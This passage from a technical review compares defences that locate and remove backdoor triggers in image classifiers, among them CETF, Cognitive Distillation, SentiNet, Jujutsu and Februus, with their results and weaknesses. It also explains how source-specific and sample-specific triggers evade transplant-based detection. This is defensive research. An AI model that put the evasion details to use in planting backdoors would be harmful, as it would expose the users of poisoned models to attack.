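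The losses were also surprisingly far below the limit. The defended model lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy on clean face images, which seems to leave room for a larger mask. All four values are multiples of 0.1, so perhaps the search moved in steps of that size and the next step went over the limit.

The more serious weakness is that the calibration uses only clean images. It measures how much of a clean image the defender can remove and repair without much harm, but it doesn't test whether the resulting mask would cover a trigger. A clean stop sign may produce a map spread over the whole sign, while one with a trigger sticker may produce a sharp peak on the sticker. A threshold tuned on the clean sign may therefore remove too small an area from the stickered one. The result also depends on the inpainting model. A better model would repair larger holes and so permit a lower threshold,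 even though the trigger is the same.

Zhou and colleagues make the related criticism that the right size of the region depends on the size of the trigger, which the defender does not know, so no fixed threshold will suit every attack. The defender could at least find where the chosen threshold starts to fail by planting triggers of several sizes in a copy of the model and measuring how much of each the mask covers.

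### Searching for a small rectangle that works

Some methods correct the mask after thresholding. SentiNet, for example, subtracts regions that also support another class. Zhou and colleagues' CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter (CETF) uses the thresholded map only as a rough guide, then searches for the trigger by altering images and watching the model's predictions.

CETF keeps the pixels with Grad-CAM values above 0.7, draws the smallest rectangle around them and enlarges it somewhat. Within this box, it runs a search called differential evolution. The search starts with 40 random rectangles, each described by four numbers: the two coordinates of its upper left corner, its height and its width. In every generation, each rectangle $u$ gets a rival, built from

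$$v=u+0.3\,(u_1-u_2)$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are two other rectangles picked at random. The rival takes each of its four numbers from $v$ or from $u$ with equal probability. Whichever of the two has the higher fitness survives. The fitness is

$$\text{fitness}(u)=1000\,\text{flag}(u)+1000\,\text{flips}(u)-\frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here $\text{flag}(u)$ is 1 if the model's prediction changes when the defender fills the rectangle with the image's average colour, and 0 otherwise. $\text{flips}(u)$ is the share of ten clean images that the model assigns to the same class as the suspect image after the defender pastes the rectangle onto them. The rectangle covers $s(u)$ of the image's $S$ pixels. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the best fitness has not improved for about ten.

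The formula's terms discourage both errors. In a face image of 160 by 160 pixels whose trigger is a round flag 40 pixels across, a rectangle that just fits the flag has a penalty of $1600^2/25600=100$, so its fitness is 1,900 if it passes both tests. A rectangle of 80 by 80 pixels around the same flag has a penalty of 1,600 and scores 400. A smaller rectangle over the middle of the flag might score higher than 1,900, because its area penalty is lower and it may still convert all ten clean images. But if the rim of the flag left outside it is enough to keep the prediction at the target class, $\text{flag}$ drops to 0 and the rectangle loses 1,000 points.

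The penalty works less well on small images. A traffic sign of 32 by 32 pixels has only 1,024 pixels, so a rectangle covering the whole image incurs a penalty of 1,024. Pasting that rectangle onto clean images would convert all of them, because it replaces them completely, and blanking it would usually change the prediction. It would therefore have a positive fitness of 976 despite having located nothing. On such images, the Grad-CAM box has to keep the rectangle small. Zhou and colleagues say that CETF uses Grad-CAM only to save time and could do without it, but given the formula, this is doubtful for small images.

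After the search, CETF treats the input as triggered if the best rectangle converts more than half of the clean images. The table gives the attack success rate first and clean accuracy second, as Zhou and colleagues measured them.

| Model and trigger | No defence | Februus | CETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, traffic signs, yellow 2 by 2 block | 99.18% / 99.97% | 0.49% / 77.02% | 0% / 99.97% |
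| VGG-16, faces, computed square | 100% / 95.52% | 92.83% / 89.59% | 0% / 94.77% |
| MobileNet, faces, flag at random positions | 99.39% / 93.30% | 3.48% / 75.56% | 0.72% / 93.10% |

CETF does far better than Februus in this comparison, but Februus may not have had a fair test. Februus lost 23 points of clean accuracy on traffic signs, although its own calibration allows a loss of less than 2%. Either the threshold was not calibrated that way, or the inpainting was so poor that no useful threshold would have met the limit.

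The two defences also serve different purposes. CETF filters out the images it flags and uses the extracted triggers to retrain the model. An attack success rate of 0% therefore means that it caught the triggered images, but does not show whether the model could recognise the face once the trigger was gone. Zhou and colleagues measured clean accuracy and attack success, but not restored accuracy.

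The difference between detecting and removing triggers matters most when an image contains several. With two flags on a face, CETF's attack success rate was 0% and Februus's was 28.5%. With three, the rates were 0% and 50.9%. CETF can catch such an image by finding just one flag that converts the clean images, but Februus has to remove every flag because any left behind can still activate the backdoor. The 0% therefore does not show that CETF's single rectangle would make a good mask for removal. In tests with flags of random size, between 10 and 50 pixels across, CETF let through 0.38% of attacks and Februus 20.8%. This comparison is more directly relevant to the fixed threshold.

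The search takes a lot of computation because each rectangle needs one classification with the region blanked and ten with it pasted. A full run of 100 generations would try 4,040 rectangles, or about 44,000 classifications for one image. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the search stopped after 11 generations, which would still take roughly 5,300 classifications. They report times for repairing the model but none for searching an image. For comparison, Doan and colleagues report 6 to 30 milliseconds for the whole of Februus, including inpainting. Using fewer rectangles would save time, but with 10 instead of 40, the attack success rate on traffic signs rose from 0% to 15.49%.

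Zhou and colleagues show example images in which the rectangles land on the triggers, but they do not measure the overlap. Good detection is weak evidence that the rectangles outline the triggers accurately because, as the paper notes, even an incomplete trigger can cause other images to be misclassified.

### Learning the mask pixel by pixel

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, dispense with both the saliency map and the rectangle. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the model's output. It gives each pixel a mask value between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep) and adjusts these values by gradient descent to minimise

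$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x_{cp})\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,TV(m)$$

where

$$x_{cp}=x\odot m+(1-m)\odot\delta$$

The image $x_{cp}$ keeps the pixels of $x$ where the mask $m$ is close to 1 and replaces the rest with a random colour $\delta$. The first term of the objective penalises differences between the model's outputs on $x$ and $x_{cp}$. The second adds up the mask values, so it favours a small mask. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered specks. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the three terms.

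The random colour changes at every step. If the discarded pixels were always black, a black sticker would look the same whether or not the mask kept it. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and eleven backdoor attacks. For clean images, the mask was large and lay on the main object. For triggers made of small patches or scattered pixels, it picked out the key parts of the trigger. Eight of the attacks used triggers that covered the whole image, but the masks were still small and sparse, and they lay away from the main object. The model apparently relied on only a few details of these triggers.

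To check this, they kept only the parts of each trigger that the mask marked, restored the clean pixels elsewhere, and trained new backdoored models on the resulting images. This reduced the eight whole-image triggers to about 40% of the image, and the attacks still succeeded about as often as before. But the test images carried the full triggers, so the experiment shows that part of a trigger is enough to plant a backdoor but doesn't show that the same part is enough to activate one. Even 40% of the image is a very large area to cut out and inpaint.

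The small masks are more useful for detection. The defender runs the method on a few trusted images, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the summed mask values, and flags any later image whose sum is at or below

$$t=\mu-\gamma\sigma$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strict the test is. If clean masks sum to 300 on average with a standard deviation of 60, and $\gamma$ is 2, the defender flags anything at or below 180 (invented figures).

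Huang and colleagues tested this detector with twelve attacks, six network designs and three image datasets. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. The version that compares the network's raw class scores averaged 96.45% on training images and 94.90% on test images. A version that compares the last convolutional layer's features was somewhat weaker, at 91.74%. The best competing detector averaged 82.51% on test images.

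Individual results varied around the averages. On test images, the class-score version reached an AUROC of 94.72% for ordinary patch triggers on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.66% for a rival detector that blends the suspect image with clean ones. The class-score version's weakest result was 85.31%, for an attack that leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many clean images a given $\gamma$ would flag.

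In these tests, the attacker can poison the data but cannot control the training, which is an easier case than the usual one for removal defences. Huang and colleagues report that attackers who know the method can partly evade it if they accept a less successful or more visible attack.

Cognitive Distillation can miss part of a trigger because it finds pixels that are sufficient for the prediction, whereas removal must leave no pixels that could still produce it. Suppose that either half of a sticker is enough to make the model answer "speed limit". The smallest sufficient mask covers only one half, so a defender who cuts out that half leaves the other in place, and the backdoor still works. CETF's $\text{flag}$ term would catch this because it checks the prediction after blanking the region. A defender could add the same check to Cognitive Distillation.

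The main results measure detection and show the location of the masks only in example pictures, so there is no overlap score to compare with Grad-CAM's. The compute needed is between that of Grad-CAM and that of a full CETF search only if the optimisation converges quickly, because every step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network and the optimisation starts again for each image.

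In principle, a defender could also train a model to outline triggers directly. Xue, Qian and Xu published a framework for this, Backdoor Trigger Segmentation, in 2026 (segmentation means assigning every pixel in an image to a region). *Beyond Small Patches* credits it with localising diverse trigger regions, but argues that existing methods, including this one, do not combine localisation with a check that the region causes the backdoored prediction and a repair of that region alone. This is a fair description of what a removal defence needs, but *Beyond Small Patches* did not include Backdoor Trigger Segmentation among the three defences it tested itself against.

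## Testing whether the region carries a trigger

Every prediction has a most salient region, whether or not the image carries a trigger. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) warns that the object the model is supposed to recognise may also be highly active in the map.

Februus repairs every image, which does some damage to the clean ones. A defender who wants to leave clean images unchanged has to find out whether the region contains a trigger. SentiNet trims the region and then checks it with the transplant test.

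### Subtracting the masks of other classes

SentiNet first looks for other classes the image might contain. It cuts the image into segments with selective search, an algorithm that groups pixels by patterns and edges, and runs the model on each segment. It ignores segments for which the model predicts the same class as for the whole image, and keeps the $k$ most confident classes among the rest. Chou and colleagues advise setting $k$ slightly above the usual number of classes in an image. They use 2, since an ImageNet picture contains about 1.5 classes. On the stickered stop sign, the model should classify a segment that shows the sign without the sticker as "stop".

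Next, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and one for each proposed class. It turns each map into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of the map's maximum. This threshold is much lower than the 0.5 to 0.8 in Februus, so the masks are large and often include harmless content. To trim the predicted class's mask, SentiNet removes any area that also appears in a proposed class's mask.

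In the running example, the map for "speed limit" was $\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. Its mask at 15% covers both right-hand cells, although the upper one shows mostly the sign. Suppose the weights for "stop" are −0.1 for the sticker's feature map and 0.6 for the sign's. The map for "stop" is then $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.33\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$, and its mask covers every cell except the bottom right one. Subtracting this mask from the "speed limit" mask leaves only the cell with the sticker.

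Subtraction can also delete the trigger. If the sticker happens to raise the "stop" score slightly, with a weight of 0.1, the map for "stop" becomes $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.67\\0.5&0.33\end{pmatrix}$. All four cells are above 15%, so nothing remains after the subtraction. SentiNet has some protection against this because it keeps the untrimmed mask as a candidate too. With two proposed classes, it therefore has up to three regions to test. (The published pseudocode does not make clear how the scores of several regions combine into one.)

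SentiNet cuts the region out with Grad-CAM masks and uses segmentation only to propose classes. Guo and colleagues, however, list recognisable edges among the properties a trigger must have for SentiNet to work, because they take the segmentation to be what cuts the trigger out. But sharp edges seem to matter more for the sign than for the sticker.

### Separating forced predictions from covered objects

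SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto a set of clean test images, 100 in the experiments, and counts how many of them the model assigns to the suspect image's predicted class $y$. For $n$ test images $x_j$ and a region $r$, this fooled count is

$$F=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model assigns } x_j \text{ with } r \text{ on it to class } y\big]$$

A high count can also come from a harmless region that is large enough to hide the object in the test image, leaving the model little to classify except the pasted content. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the same shape filled by an inert pattern, such as random noise or a checkerboard, to which the model responds weakly. It records the model's average confidence, $C$, in whatever classes it predicts. When $C$ is high, the shape leaves enough of the test images visible for the model to classify them confidently. If the original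 region still changes most of the predictions, the cause must be its content rather than its size.

Each input thus gives a point with coordinates $C$ and $F$. To find out where clean inputs fall, the defender runs the whole procedure on images known to be clean. SentiNet divides the range of $C$ into intervals, takes the highest fooled count in each and fits a curve to these points by least squares. It flags a new input if the input lies above the curve by more than a margin, which depends on how far clean inputs themselves stray beyond it. The defender needs no example of a trigger at any stage. (As printed, the pseudocode measures this margin from the points below the curve. That looks like a slip, and anyone rebuilding the method should follow the description in the text.)

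The table applies both scores to three regions, using invented numbers throughout. The clean curve is $F=5+90(1-C)^2$, and none of the 100 test images belongs to either of the predicted classes. The example omits the margin for simplicity.

| Region and prediction | Fooled count, $F$ | Confidence with noise, $C$ | Height of the clean curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, "speed limit" | 94 | 0.90 | 5.9 | Flagged |
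| Clean stop sign that fills most of the frame, "stop" | 40 | 0.35 | 43.0 | Passed |
| Clean stop sign in the distance, complete but small, "stop" | 45 | 0.85 | 7.0 | Flagged |

The sticker converts almost every test image, while noise of the same shape barely lowers the model's confidence. The large clean sign converts 40 images, which would look suspicious without the noise result. Noise of that shape lowers the confidence to 0.35, and at that level even clean regions can convert 43 images.

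The distant sign is a false alarm. Its region is small and contains a complete stop sign, so a test image with this region pasted on it does show a stop sign, and the model correctly labels it as one. No choice of curve can prevent this false alarm, because the region behaves as a weak trigger would.

CETF, the evolutionary search, uses a simpler rule and flags any region that converts more than half of its test images. Both clean signs in the table would pass under that rule, but so would a trigger that converted 45 images. SentiNet would catch that trigger if its region were small. Chou and colleagues fitted a curve because they found it hard to choose fixed limits for the two scores or decide which should count more.

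### Detection rates

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models that other researchers had released. One was a trojaned VGG-16 face recogniser, whose makers had computed a square trigger for the finished network and then adjusted the weights so that the network responded to it. The other was Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector with the yellow flower as its trigger. The remaining tests used adversarial patches against a clean VGG-16 ImageNet classifier.

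The detection rates below count only attacks that fooled the model. The rates for the two backdoored models come from the raw counts because the paper's text mixes up some labels, using "false negatives" for clean images that SentiNet flagged.

| Model and attack | Attacks that fooled the model | Detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face recogniser, square trigger | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.25%) |
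| Backdoored road-sign detector, yellow flower | 134 of 145 | 114 (85.1%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| Clean ImageNet classifier, digital patch | 338 of 400 | 333 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
| Clean ImageNet classifier, printed patch on video | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 9.8% of 610 frames |

For the face result, SentiNet used random noise as the inert pattern. With a checkerboard, it flagged two clean images instead of one and detected the same share of attacks, so the choice of pattern made little difference there.

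Chou and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.22%. This is the mean of five runs, which include the face recogniser twice, once for each inert pattern, and exclude the video. Across the two backdoored models, SentiNet detected 479 of 502 attacks, or 95.4%, but the rate differed greatly between them.

A false alarm rate of 13.1% is high for a road-sign system. If one sign in a thousand carried a sticker, SentiNet would flag around 150 clean signs for every sticker it caught. Rejecting 13% of clean signs would make the system unusable, but inpainting them would harm only those that the model then misclassified.

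Chou and colleagues attribute the weak road-sign result to a coarse layer. The road-sign detector computes its Grad-CAM maps on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, compared with 16 by 16 in the face recogniser, so each cell covers about 1.8 times as much of the image and the mask is more likely to include content unrelated to the trigger. This content is copied onto the test images with the rest of the region and makes both scores noisier. In their plot of the road-sign results, clean and attacked images are indeed widely scattered, and some of each fall on the wrong side of the boundary, while those of the face recogniser form tight groups.

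The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the grid on either model, and the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the number of classes. The road-sign detector has only three, and each of the 100 test images was equally likely to come from any of them. About a third of the images would therefore already belong to the predicted class before SentiNet pasted anything. The pseudocode counts every test image that ends up in that class, so unless the actual program left these out, even a harmless region would start with a fooled count of about 33. For a face recogniser with thousands of people, the count would start close to zero.

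SentiNet can work well on road signs. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested it on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes, with an ordinary trigger that works on any sign. When set to detect 95% of the attacks, SentiNet flagged only 0.08% of clean images.

The video test is the most realistic of the four but also the narrowest. Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it, in various positions. The patch fooled the model in every frame where it appeared, and the model classified all the other frames correctly. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 541 frames amount to far fewer than 541 separate trials. But a real camera also supplies many frames of the same scene, which the defender can combine. Chou and colleagues report that a majority vote over every ten frames classified all of the clean video correctly and rejected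 all of the attacked video.

### Placing the region on the test image

SentiNet did much worse when another team tested it. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) ran it on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier with adversarial patches covering 5% to 7% of the image. It detected 73.04% of the attacks and flagged 7.66% of clean images. The original digital test used a VGG-16 and patches covering around 25% of the image, so both results may be accurate for their own conditions. Most stickers on road signs are closer in size to the smaller patches.

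Chen and colleagues blame the missed patches on mask subtraction, which removes a patch that lies in an area shared by several maps. This is hard to reconcile with SentiNet's published algorithm, which keeps the untrimmed mask. Perhaps Chen and colleagues' version tested only the trimmed ones. They blame the false alarms on random placement. If a clean region lands on the main object in a test image and replaces it, the model may well return the region's own class. In one of their examples, part of a photograph of a sloth bear covers the animal in the test image, and the model again outputs "sloth bear".

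Jujutsu, their own detector, changes both steps. It computes a saliency map with SmoothGrad and averages each value with its neighbours, so that a single stray pixel cannot become the peak. It then draws a box around the peak containing about 20% of the image's pixels. It pastes the box onto the least salient part of each of two clean images, where it is unlikely to cover anything important. It flags the input only if the model gives both images the same class as the original. On the same ImageNet patches, this test detected 96.9% of the attacks and flagged about 4% of clean images. Also checking whether the prediction changes after inpainting reduced false alarms to 1.74%.

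The false alarms of the pasting test depended strongly on the kind of image:

| Images | Clean inputs flagged by Jujutsu's pasting test |
|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0% |
| Scenes such as patios and restaurants | About 0.5% |
| Objects, 1,000 classes | About 4% |
| Objects, 10 classes | 8% to 9% |

In object photographs, the box may contain a whole small animal, just as it may contain a whole distant stop sign. When Jujutsu pasted a chihuahua onto a picture of a wading bird, the model classified the result as a chihuahua. A box from a photograph of a face usually holds only part of the face, which is rarely enough to identify the person. The test should therefore work better for face recognition than for a camera that captures small, complete road signs.

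Moving the region to a quiet corner may disable a backdoor trigger that always sat in the bottom right corner of the training images, and Jujutsu would then classify the trigger as harmless. Adversarial patches, which Chen and colleagues used in their main tests, don't carry this risk because attackers compute them to work at any position. For triggers designed for one fixed place, like that of the trojaned face recogniser, pasting the region back at its original coordinates seems safer, even if it sometimes covers an object.

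### Time per image

On a Tesla K80 graphics card, with selective search running separately, Chou and colleagues measured 2 seconds for selective search, 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 2.5 seconds for classifying the test images, a total of 4.9 seconds per input. But they give SentiNet's latency as 2.5 seconds, because they expect a leaner program to classify the images in 0.1 seconds.

The lower figure is based on the assumption that classifying a large batch takes no longer than classifying one image. Pasting each of three candidate regions onto 100 test images, then replacing it with noise on the same 100, requires 600 classifications. A modern graphics card could certainly do this much faster than the K80, but it would still take time. Guo and colleagues' survey gives the total as three times the model's ordinary running time, which does not fit either, because 2.5 seconds is 25 times as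 long as a pass of 0.1 seconds.

Chou and colleagues accept that even 2.5 seconds may be too slow for driving. Selective search takes most of that time. A neural network could segment the image in about 0.02 seconds, but they decided against using one because attackers can control the position and size of its segments.

### Triggers that pass the test

The transplant test looks for reusable triggers, so the more images a trigger converts, the further it lies from the clean curve and the easier it is to detect. The test can miss a trigger that works every time on the images the attacker cares about but has no effect on the defender's test images. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers may require a different detection step.

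An attacker can build such a trigger by making it work only on images from one class. Tang and colleagues add stickered images to the training data, giving those from a chosen source class the attacker's target label and those from some other classes their correct labels. The model learns to classify a stickered stop sign, for example, as a speed limit sign, but not to do the same for other stickered signs. When the mislabeled images made up 2% of the traffic-sign training data and the correctly labeled stickered images 1%, the model assigned 98.0% of stickered signs from the source class to the target class, compared with 4.7% of stickered signs from the other classes.

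SentiNet failed almost completely against this attack. To detect 95% of the triggered images, it had to flag 82.6% of clean traffic signs, compared with 0.08% for the ordinary trigger. On CIFAR-10 the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 85.9%. The failure came from the choice of test images rather than from poor localisation, since Tang and colleagues gave the defender the exact position of the trigger in the traffic-sign test. If 100 test images are spread evenly over 43 classes, only two or three belong to the source class, so a sticker that changes the classification of only those images looks harmless.

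A defender might recover some of the loss by choosing better test images. SentiNet's class proposals suggest what the suspect image really shows, so the defender could paste the region onto clean images of those classes instead of a random mixture. Tang and colleagues did not try this with SentiNet, but they tried something similar with STRIP, a detector that blends the suspect image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays stable. Blending only with images from the source class lowered the false alarm rate on traffic signs from 75.4% to 54.2%, which is still far too high. They think blending destroys some of the source class's features. Pasting a small region leaves most of the test image intact, so it might produce fewer false alarms.

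A sample-specific trigger is even harder to detect, because no class of test images will reveal it. During training, Nguyen and Tran give about one image in ten a trigger generated for a different image and keep the correct label, so the model learns to ignore triggers that don't match their image. In effect, this trains the model to classify images correctly in the transplant test.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting backdoor worked on 99.32% of images carrying their own trigger. The model still correctly classified 88.16% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image, and this rate was higher for handwritten digits (95.25%) and traffic signs (96.80%). A defender who moved a complete CIFAR-10 trigger onto 100 clean images would therefore see at most about 12 errors, compared with about 5 without any trigger. When Nguyen and Tran left out this part of the training, accuracy on images with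 another image's trigger fell to around 10%, so the triggers were reusable and the transplant test would have detected them.

Tang and colleagues' attack only requires the attacker to add images to the training set, whereas Nguyen and Tran's requires control of the whole training process. The removal defences also assume an attacker with that control.

Nguyen and Tran's method defeats only checks that reuse the trigger on other images, so their claim that it makes a backdoor impossible to verify is too strong. A defender can still cover the region in the original image and see whether the prediction changes. Nguyen and Tran also wrongly count Februus among the defences that try suspected triggers on clean images, though it has no such step.

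## Removing the region and restoring the image

A defender who has settled on a mask deletes the pixels inside it and fills the hole. The repaired image is

$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\bar x$$

where $x$ is the suspect image, $\bar x$ is the filling, the mask $M$ is 1 on removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The filling must not activate the backdoor again. Together with the untouched pixels, it must also leave enough of a stop sign for the model to answer "stop".

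### Flat colour and interpolation

The simplest way to fill the removed region is with a box of one colour, such as grey. This needs no data and almost no computation, and it removes the sticker completely if the mask covers it. But the box has sharp edges and is unlike anything in the training images. This may explain the loss of up to 10% that Doan and colleagues report for unrestored images, though they give no breakdown by dataset. A flat colour can also favour one class over the others, and a grey box would recreate the trigger if the attacker had chosen a plain grey square.

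Interpolation fills the hole from its surroundings. The Telea algorithm, which the free image library OpenCV includes, works inward from the edge and gives each missing pixel $p$ a weighted average of the known pixels near it:

$$\bar x(p)=\frac{\sum_{q\in N_r(p)}w(p,q)\,x(q)}{\sum_{q\in N_r(p)}w(p,q)}$$

Here $N_r(p)$ is the set of known pixels within a radius $r$ of $p$, and $w(p,q)$ is the weight of pixel $q$. The algorithm needs no training data. In *Beyond Small Patches*, filling one ImageNet-sized image took 0.020 seconds and used no GPU memory.

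Filling the hole with an average of nearby pixels cannot recreate missing structure. If the hole covers two letters of "STOP", the result is a reddish blur, though one that is unlikely to look like a speed limit. A mask that is slightly too small is a greater danger. If it misses a thin rim all the way round a plain yellow sticker, the nearest known pixels are all yellow, and with a small radius the algorithm restores most of the sticker. Enlarging the mask by a few pixels before filling would prevent this but remove a little more of the sign.

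### The generative adversarial network in Februus

Februus fills the removed region using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator, trained against it, scores how real they look. Doan and colleagues adapted an existing inpainting design with one generator and two discriminators.

To train the generator $G$, the defender takes an unlabelled clean image $x$ and covers several areas of random size and position with grey. $G$ receives the damaged image and the mask $M$, and returns a restored image $\tilde x=G(x,M)$. The masks are random because the defender does not know the trigger's size, shape or position in advance. In use, Grad-CAM provides the mask.

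During training the original pixels are known, so the generator can learn from a reconstruction loss:

$$L_{rec}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|M\odot(G(x,M)-x)\|_2\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training images, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Multiplying by $M$ restricts the comparison to the hole.

This loss alone tends to produce blur. If a hidden patch of a stop sign is equally likely to be red or white, filling it with pink gives an average loss no higher than choosing one of the two colours, and a lower loss if the training squares the error. A discriminator penalises pink because real stop signs contain no pink patches. The global discriminator $D_{global}$ takes the whole image as input and can detect, for example, that the two halves of a sign don't match. The local discriminator $D_{local}$ receives only the filled region,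 where a small blur is much easier to detect.

Each discriminator $D$ learns to give real images high scores and restored ones low scores, by minimising

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}[D(\tilde x)]-\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big]$$

The image $\hat x$ is a random blend of a real image and a restored one. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the slope of the discriminator's score close to 1, which makes the training stable. The generator then minimises

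$$L_{rec}-\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}[D_{global}(\tilde x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}[D_{local}(\tilde x)]\big)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much a realistic look counts against an exact match. Training alternates between several updates of the discriminators and one of the generator. (The paper writes the generator's discriminator terms with the same symbol as $L_D$, but they have the opposite sign. Anyone rebuilding the restorer should use the signs above.)

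The generator's training images must be clean. If the defender used the attacker's poisoned training set, some of the "real" images would contain the yellow sticker, and the generator could learn to complete a sticker that the mask only partly covers.

Even a well-trained generator can fill the region with the wrong content, because neither part of its loss depends on the true class. If a sticker hides the first digit of an 80 km/h sign, a "3" looks just as real as an "8". Doan and colleagues suggest also training the GAN on labelled images, with an objective that rewards correct classification after the repair. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this. Its defence passes the entire image through a network that learns to discard triggers, and the network's loss includes the term $-\log p(y\mid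 x^\circ)$, where $p(y\mid x^\circ)$ is the classifier's probability for the true label $y$ given the filtered image $x^\circ$. A filter trained only to reconstruct images performed worse. Adding such a term to Februus would remove one of its advantages, which is that the defender can train the GAN without labelled images.

### Masked autoencoders and diffusion models

A GAN of this kind has to be trained separately for each type of image, but a masked autoencoder can be used already trained. It is a vision transformer that learns by predicting missing patches of ordinary photographs, typically with three quarters of the patches hidden. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses public autoencoders trained on ImageNet, so the defender needs no images from the task. The model works on a grid of 14 by 14 patches. The defence enlarges small images to 224 by 224 pixels, restores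 them and shrinks them again.

Sun and colleagues expect the restored patches to be free of triggers because nothing in the rest of the image should cause the trigger to be reproduced. This holds only if the mask covers the whole trigger. To handle imperfect masks, their method gives every patch a trigger score and restores the image five times. The first restoration hides patches that score above 0.6, and the threshold then drops by 0.05 each time until it reaches 0.4. The final fill averages each pixel over the restorations in which it was hidden.

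Suppose the centre of the sticker scores 0.62 and its rim 0.42. All five masks hide the centre, but only the last hides the rim. In the first four restorations, the rim remains in the autoencoder's input, so the autoencoder may reproduce part of the sticker. Averaging in the cleaner fifth restoration reduces this error but does not remove it. The defence also raises all five thresholds if the widest mask would hide more than a quarter of the image.

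Sun and colleagues do not report a run time. With their settings, the method needs about 50 restorations per image, most of them to locate the trigger. If the defender already had a mask, filling it would take only one restoration.

They tested two sizes of autoencoder, which gives a rough idea of how much the quality of the filling matters. On CIFAR-10, the larger one raised restored accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.1%. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 73.9%, compared with 82.3% for the undefended model on clean images. Small errors in the filling probably do more harm when many classes look alike, although the larger autoencoder may also have found the triggers more accurately.

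Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. For inpainting, the surrounding pixels guide the process, often together with a text prompt. These models also come ready-made, but they are slow. *Beyond Small Patches*, which uses one called Stable Diffusion for larger images, measured 5.87 seconds and 4.85 GB of graphics memory for one fill on an RTX 4090 graphics card. That is about 290 times as long as interpolation. (It also reports roughly 7 seconds of inpainting for an image with about 50 regions to try, which is hard to reconcile with 5.87 seconds for each.)

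*Beyond Small Patches* uses a generic prompt. To improve the picture by naming its class, a defender would have to rely on the backdoored model's own prediction. If a sticker made that model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the prompt would name a speed limit sign and the diffusion model might draw one.

A diffusion model can generate false evidence even without such a prompt. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence that adds some noise to the whole image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It changed people's expressions and facial features, and sometimes failed to recover the digits on traffic signs. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, about 16% of attacks still succeeded after DiffPure, compared with less than 1% after the masked autoencoder. DiffPure has no mask, so it alters harmless pixels and never fully deletes the suspicious ones. Diffusion inpainting avoids both problems,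 but it can still generate false details inside the hole, so it is a bad choice for a large hole over a face.

*MSID* (Popovici, 2025), a master's thesis, is the closest test of diffusion inpainting with a saliency map, but it addresses adversarial noise, which is small changes to an image that fool a model without a backdoor. The defence blanks out groups of similar neighbouring pixels at several scales, records which groups affect the prediction, and repaints those with a diffusion model. A final step removes visible artefacts. Popovici reports 90.86% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and, under a strong standard attack, gains over earlier purification methods of up to 5.42% on CIFAR-10 and 10.75% on ImageNet. These results show that a classifier can often classify repaired images correctly. They are weaker evidence about sticker triggers, because adversarial noise is faint and easily disturbed,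 whereas a leftover piece of sticker may still activate a backdoor.

A GAN seems the best compromise between speed and detail for a defender with plenty of unlabelled images of one kind, such as cropped traffic signs. A masked autoencoder is more convenient for a defender without such images. For small images with small holes, interpolation is worth trying first. Doan and colleagues compare their GAN only with leaving the hole unrestored, so it's unclear how much better it works than interpolation.

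### The original Februus results

Doan and colleagues trained a backdoored classifier for each of four datasets, with triggers on 10% of the training images. All four attacks succeeded on 100% of triggered images before the repair.

| Dataset | Network | Trigger | Attack success rate after repair | Restored accuracy | Clean accuracy without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | Flower, 8 by 8 pixels in a 32 by 32 image | 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% |
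| GTSRB, German traffic signs | 7 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | Post-it note | 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% |
| BTSR, Belgian traffic signs | ResNet-18 | Flower, 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image | 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% |
| VGGFace2, faces of 170 people | VGG-16 | Flag badge or facial tattoo | 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% |

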